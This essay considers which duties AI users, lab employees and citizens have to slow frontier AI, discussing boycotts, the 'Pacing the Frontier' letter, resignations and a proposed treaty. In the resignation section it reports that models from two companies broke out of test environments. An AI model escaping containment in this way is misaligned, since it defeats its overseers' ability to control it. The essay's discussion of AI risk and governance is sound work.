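A person who quietly stops using ChatGPT because she disapproves of it is practising unilateral restraint. The organisers of QuitGPT instead make demands that OpenAI can meet, and promise to end the campaign once it has met them. They want to impose a loss on OpenAI until it changes, much as Hardin's fine imposes a loss on a herder who adds an animal. They do not claim that asking a chatbot for a recipe harms anyone.

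Sinnott-Armstrong listed boycotts among the things a citizen should do instead of worrying about his own emissions, and Cripps would count joining one as a way to promote collective action. The no-difference objection still applies to each member, as it does to each voter. But a member who says why she is leaving, and asks others to leave too, adds to a threat the company can see. A boycott is weaker than the agreements Johnson had in mind because it has no way to check whether members have cancelled or to penalize those who come back.

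The success of the QuitGPT boycott may also conflict with reducing AI risk. The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted it, argues that effective boycotts are narrow and easy, and this one was easy because people could switch to a rival in seconds. But someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini is still paying a frontier developer. That punishes OpenAI for its politics without slowing the AI race, and it may help a competitor catch up.

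In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues for a boycott in response to the dangers of AI. He does not expect human extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants to pause untrustworthy AI until it becomes reliable, and he wants the United States to make a deal with China. He was optimistic about regulation when he testified to the Senate in 2023. Since then, he writes, nothing substantial has come to a vote, and he now leans towards a boycott as a last resort.

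So Marcus sees a boycott as the last resort once politics has failed, while Johnson reverses that order and turns to politics when restraint fails. A boycott of all generative AI has the right target but loses the advantage Bregman describes, because users have no rival to switch to and people who use AI at work would have to give up far more than QuitGPT asked. A user who shares Marcus's fears could agree to join if enough others do, or could join a narrower boycott of the company with the worst safety record.

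### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and 1,224 had signed by the next day. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and political means of controlling how fast the whole field advances, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

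The statement gave Johnson's reason for not acting alone, which is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem using game theory. Several signers added comments, which Mowshowitz collects in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival therefore depends on coordination. Another OpenAI employee praised the letter for asking the government to do what the companies could not do alone. The signers applied this reasoning to AI without citing the philosophers.

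Signing required little courage for most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and signing committed nobody to do anything. By one count that evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so perhaps some still feared the consequences.

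Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the statement was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz partly agreed but thought that stronger wording would have lost signatures. Organisers usually face this choice, and Johnson's duty leaves open how much of the truth they may omit to get more people to sign.

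### Replaceability

The effect of an employee's resignation is the difference between her work and her replacement's, plus any delay while the company finds and trains that person. It therefore depends on her replaceability, the extent to which another worker would do what she declines to do. Resigning may seem to achieve nothing because somebody else will take the job, as Glover's weapons scientist reasoned.

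The reasoning that Kaufmann and colleagues used for fuel also works for labour. When a specialist leaves the field, pay rises slightly, which attracts other people and leads companies to hire fewer. If a one-unit rise in pay would bring in *S* more people and reduce the number that companies want to employ by *D*, the part of her withdrawal that remains is

*D* ÷ (*D* + *S*).

If nobody else can learn the work in time, *S* is zero and the field shrinks by one specialist. If *S* equals *D*, half of that effect remains. If *S* is nine times *D*, as it might be for an ordinary programming job, a tenth remains. A company that will pay almost anything for talent has a very small *D*, so even a few potential recruits can largely replace the person who left.

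An employee who moves to a rival has not left the field. If she does leave the field and her company replaces her with someone from another frontier developer, that developer now has the vacancy, and the field is still smaller unless someone new joins it.

A scarce specialist also makes a much larger contribution than a driver does. Suppose 500 people do most of the work that makes a company's models more capable. Each then does about 1/500 of it, which is 250,000 times a subscriber's share of OpenAI's revenue. Cripps denied that polluters must give priority to ending their own pollution, but only because each one's effect on any victim is too small to notice. A leading researcher cannot be sure that her own effect is that small.

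An employee's work may also reduce the danger. If a careful safety researcher resigns and a careless one replaces her, the risk may go up. Her resignation may lower the risk if her work mainly reassured the public or let the company release models sooner. The case for resigning is therefore stronger for people who make models more capable than for those who look for faults in them.

### Resignation as a message

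On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

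Coxon's resignation mattered because it made people listen. If he had quietly taken another job, his absence would probably have made little difference to Anthropic's research. His resignation was the kind of signal Lawford-Smith recommends, since a person who only wants attention is less likely to give up such a career. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report a surge of public interest in AI risk in the days after he resigned, which the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then strengthened.

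Others had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time important members of Anthropic's staff publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Support from colleagues who had stayed made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

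The next resignation probably won't have the same effect. Coxon's became famous partly because it came weeks after both companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments. An employee with no public profile should expect her departure to get much less attention, and ask whether she could say the same things without leaving.

### Refusing some of the work

Besides resigning or carrying on as before, a researcher can refuse to help make models more capable or to work on automating AI research, and offer to do something else. She then withholds the work she thinks is dangerous but keeps her contacts and her influence over colleagues. Her manager may give the task to a colleague, but unlike the herder, she can talk to that person first.

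Employees could also make a conditional offer, like the boat owner's. Each could promise to stop certain work if, say, 200 colleagues at the company promised the same. Nobody would have to risk a job alone, and the company could not quickly replace 200 specialists who stopped together. More than 300 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, so enough people share the concern to make such an offer possible, though signing a request to the government is far easier than refusing an assignment.

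The hardest objection to the letter is that advocacy can excuse well-paid participation. An AI researcher, like her employer, may get rich while waiting for a law, and signing a letter lets her feel that she is on the right side. Most leading AI researchers, unlike Glover's obscure scientist, could easily find other work. If a researcher believes there is a one in ten chance that her industry will kill everyone, she needs a better reason for helping than that a competitor would do the work if she didn't.

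An employee can have a good reason to stay at an AI company if she is actually reducing the danger, or warning the public with an authority she would lose by leaving. Under these arguments, easily replaced staff, such as most people in sales or routine programming, may put advocacy first, but a scarce specialist who makes models more capable and thinks the result is too dangerous should stop that work, say publicly why, and invite others to join her.

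### Citizens and the treaty

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They therefore want an international treaty that stops all countries from developing it. Supporters of such a treaty admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that enforcement creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They consider these drawbacks better than a race to superintelligence.

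On this view, every frontier developer, like Johnson's poisoner, could do all the damage alone, so each must stop regardless of what the others do. But one company stopping would not save anyone if another carried on, so safety also requires the treaty, even though the duty to stop does not depend on it.

Cripps's mimicking duty requires a person to do what a fair scheme would require of her. A treaty on superintelligence would require ordinary citizens, who do not train models, to give up little except some future products. That leaves them with the promotional duty. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly ask readers to contact their representatives, talk about the danger and take part in lawful protest. They have also invited people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge, which protects each person from marching almost alone. The Center for AI Safety reported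 in 2025 that over 50,000 people had signed a separate call to prohibit superintelligence.

Some experimental evidence shows that contacting legislators works, though on other subjects. The political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. That is a large effect, but few lobbyists spend money opposing anti-bullying bills. A treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. If 55 senators already supported one and calls raised the chance of a yes vote from each of the other 45 by 12 percentage points, the expected number of votes would rise to about 60, still short of the 67 needed.

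State governments have been more responsive, and several have passed laws on frontier AI. But the legislators who led the writing of three of these laws did not think state law was enough. In a September 2026 letter to AI companies, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Captured politics and near harm

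The industry's money gives Marcus some reason for his pessimism. If Leading the Future can defeat candidates who favour regulation, a letter to a legislator achieves less than it did in Michigan. QuitGPT's organisers have responded by turning to elections. Their *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse the super PAC's money, and Senator Edward Markey is among those who have agreed. Johnson's argument supports this political response, because people who cannot win under the present rules for campaign money can try to change those rules first.

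Political solutions take time, and people who fear a catastrophe within a few years may not have it. Kahn's duty of restraint applies when a harm is close and governing bodies would act too late, but only where restraint could help. Users therefore have little duty to abstain, since their cancellations would hardly slow anything, and citizens who have no part in the work have none. The duty falls most heavily on companies and their hardest-to-replace staff, who could delay the next model by stopping together. A short timeline therefore weakens the case for relying on a treaty campaign, and gives the people who can slow the work themselves less excuse to wait for one.
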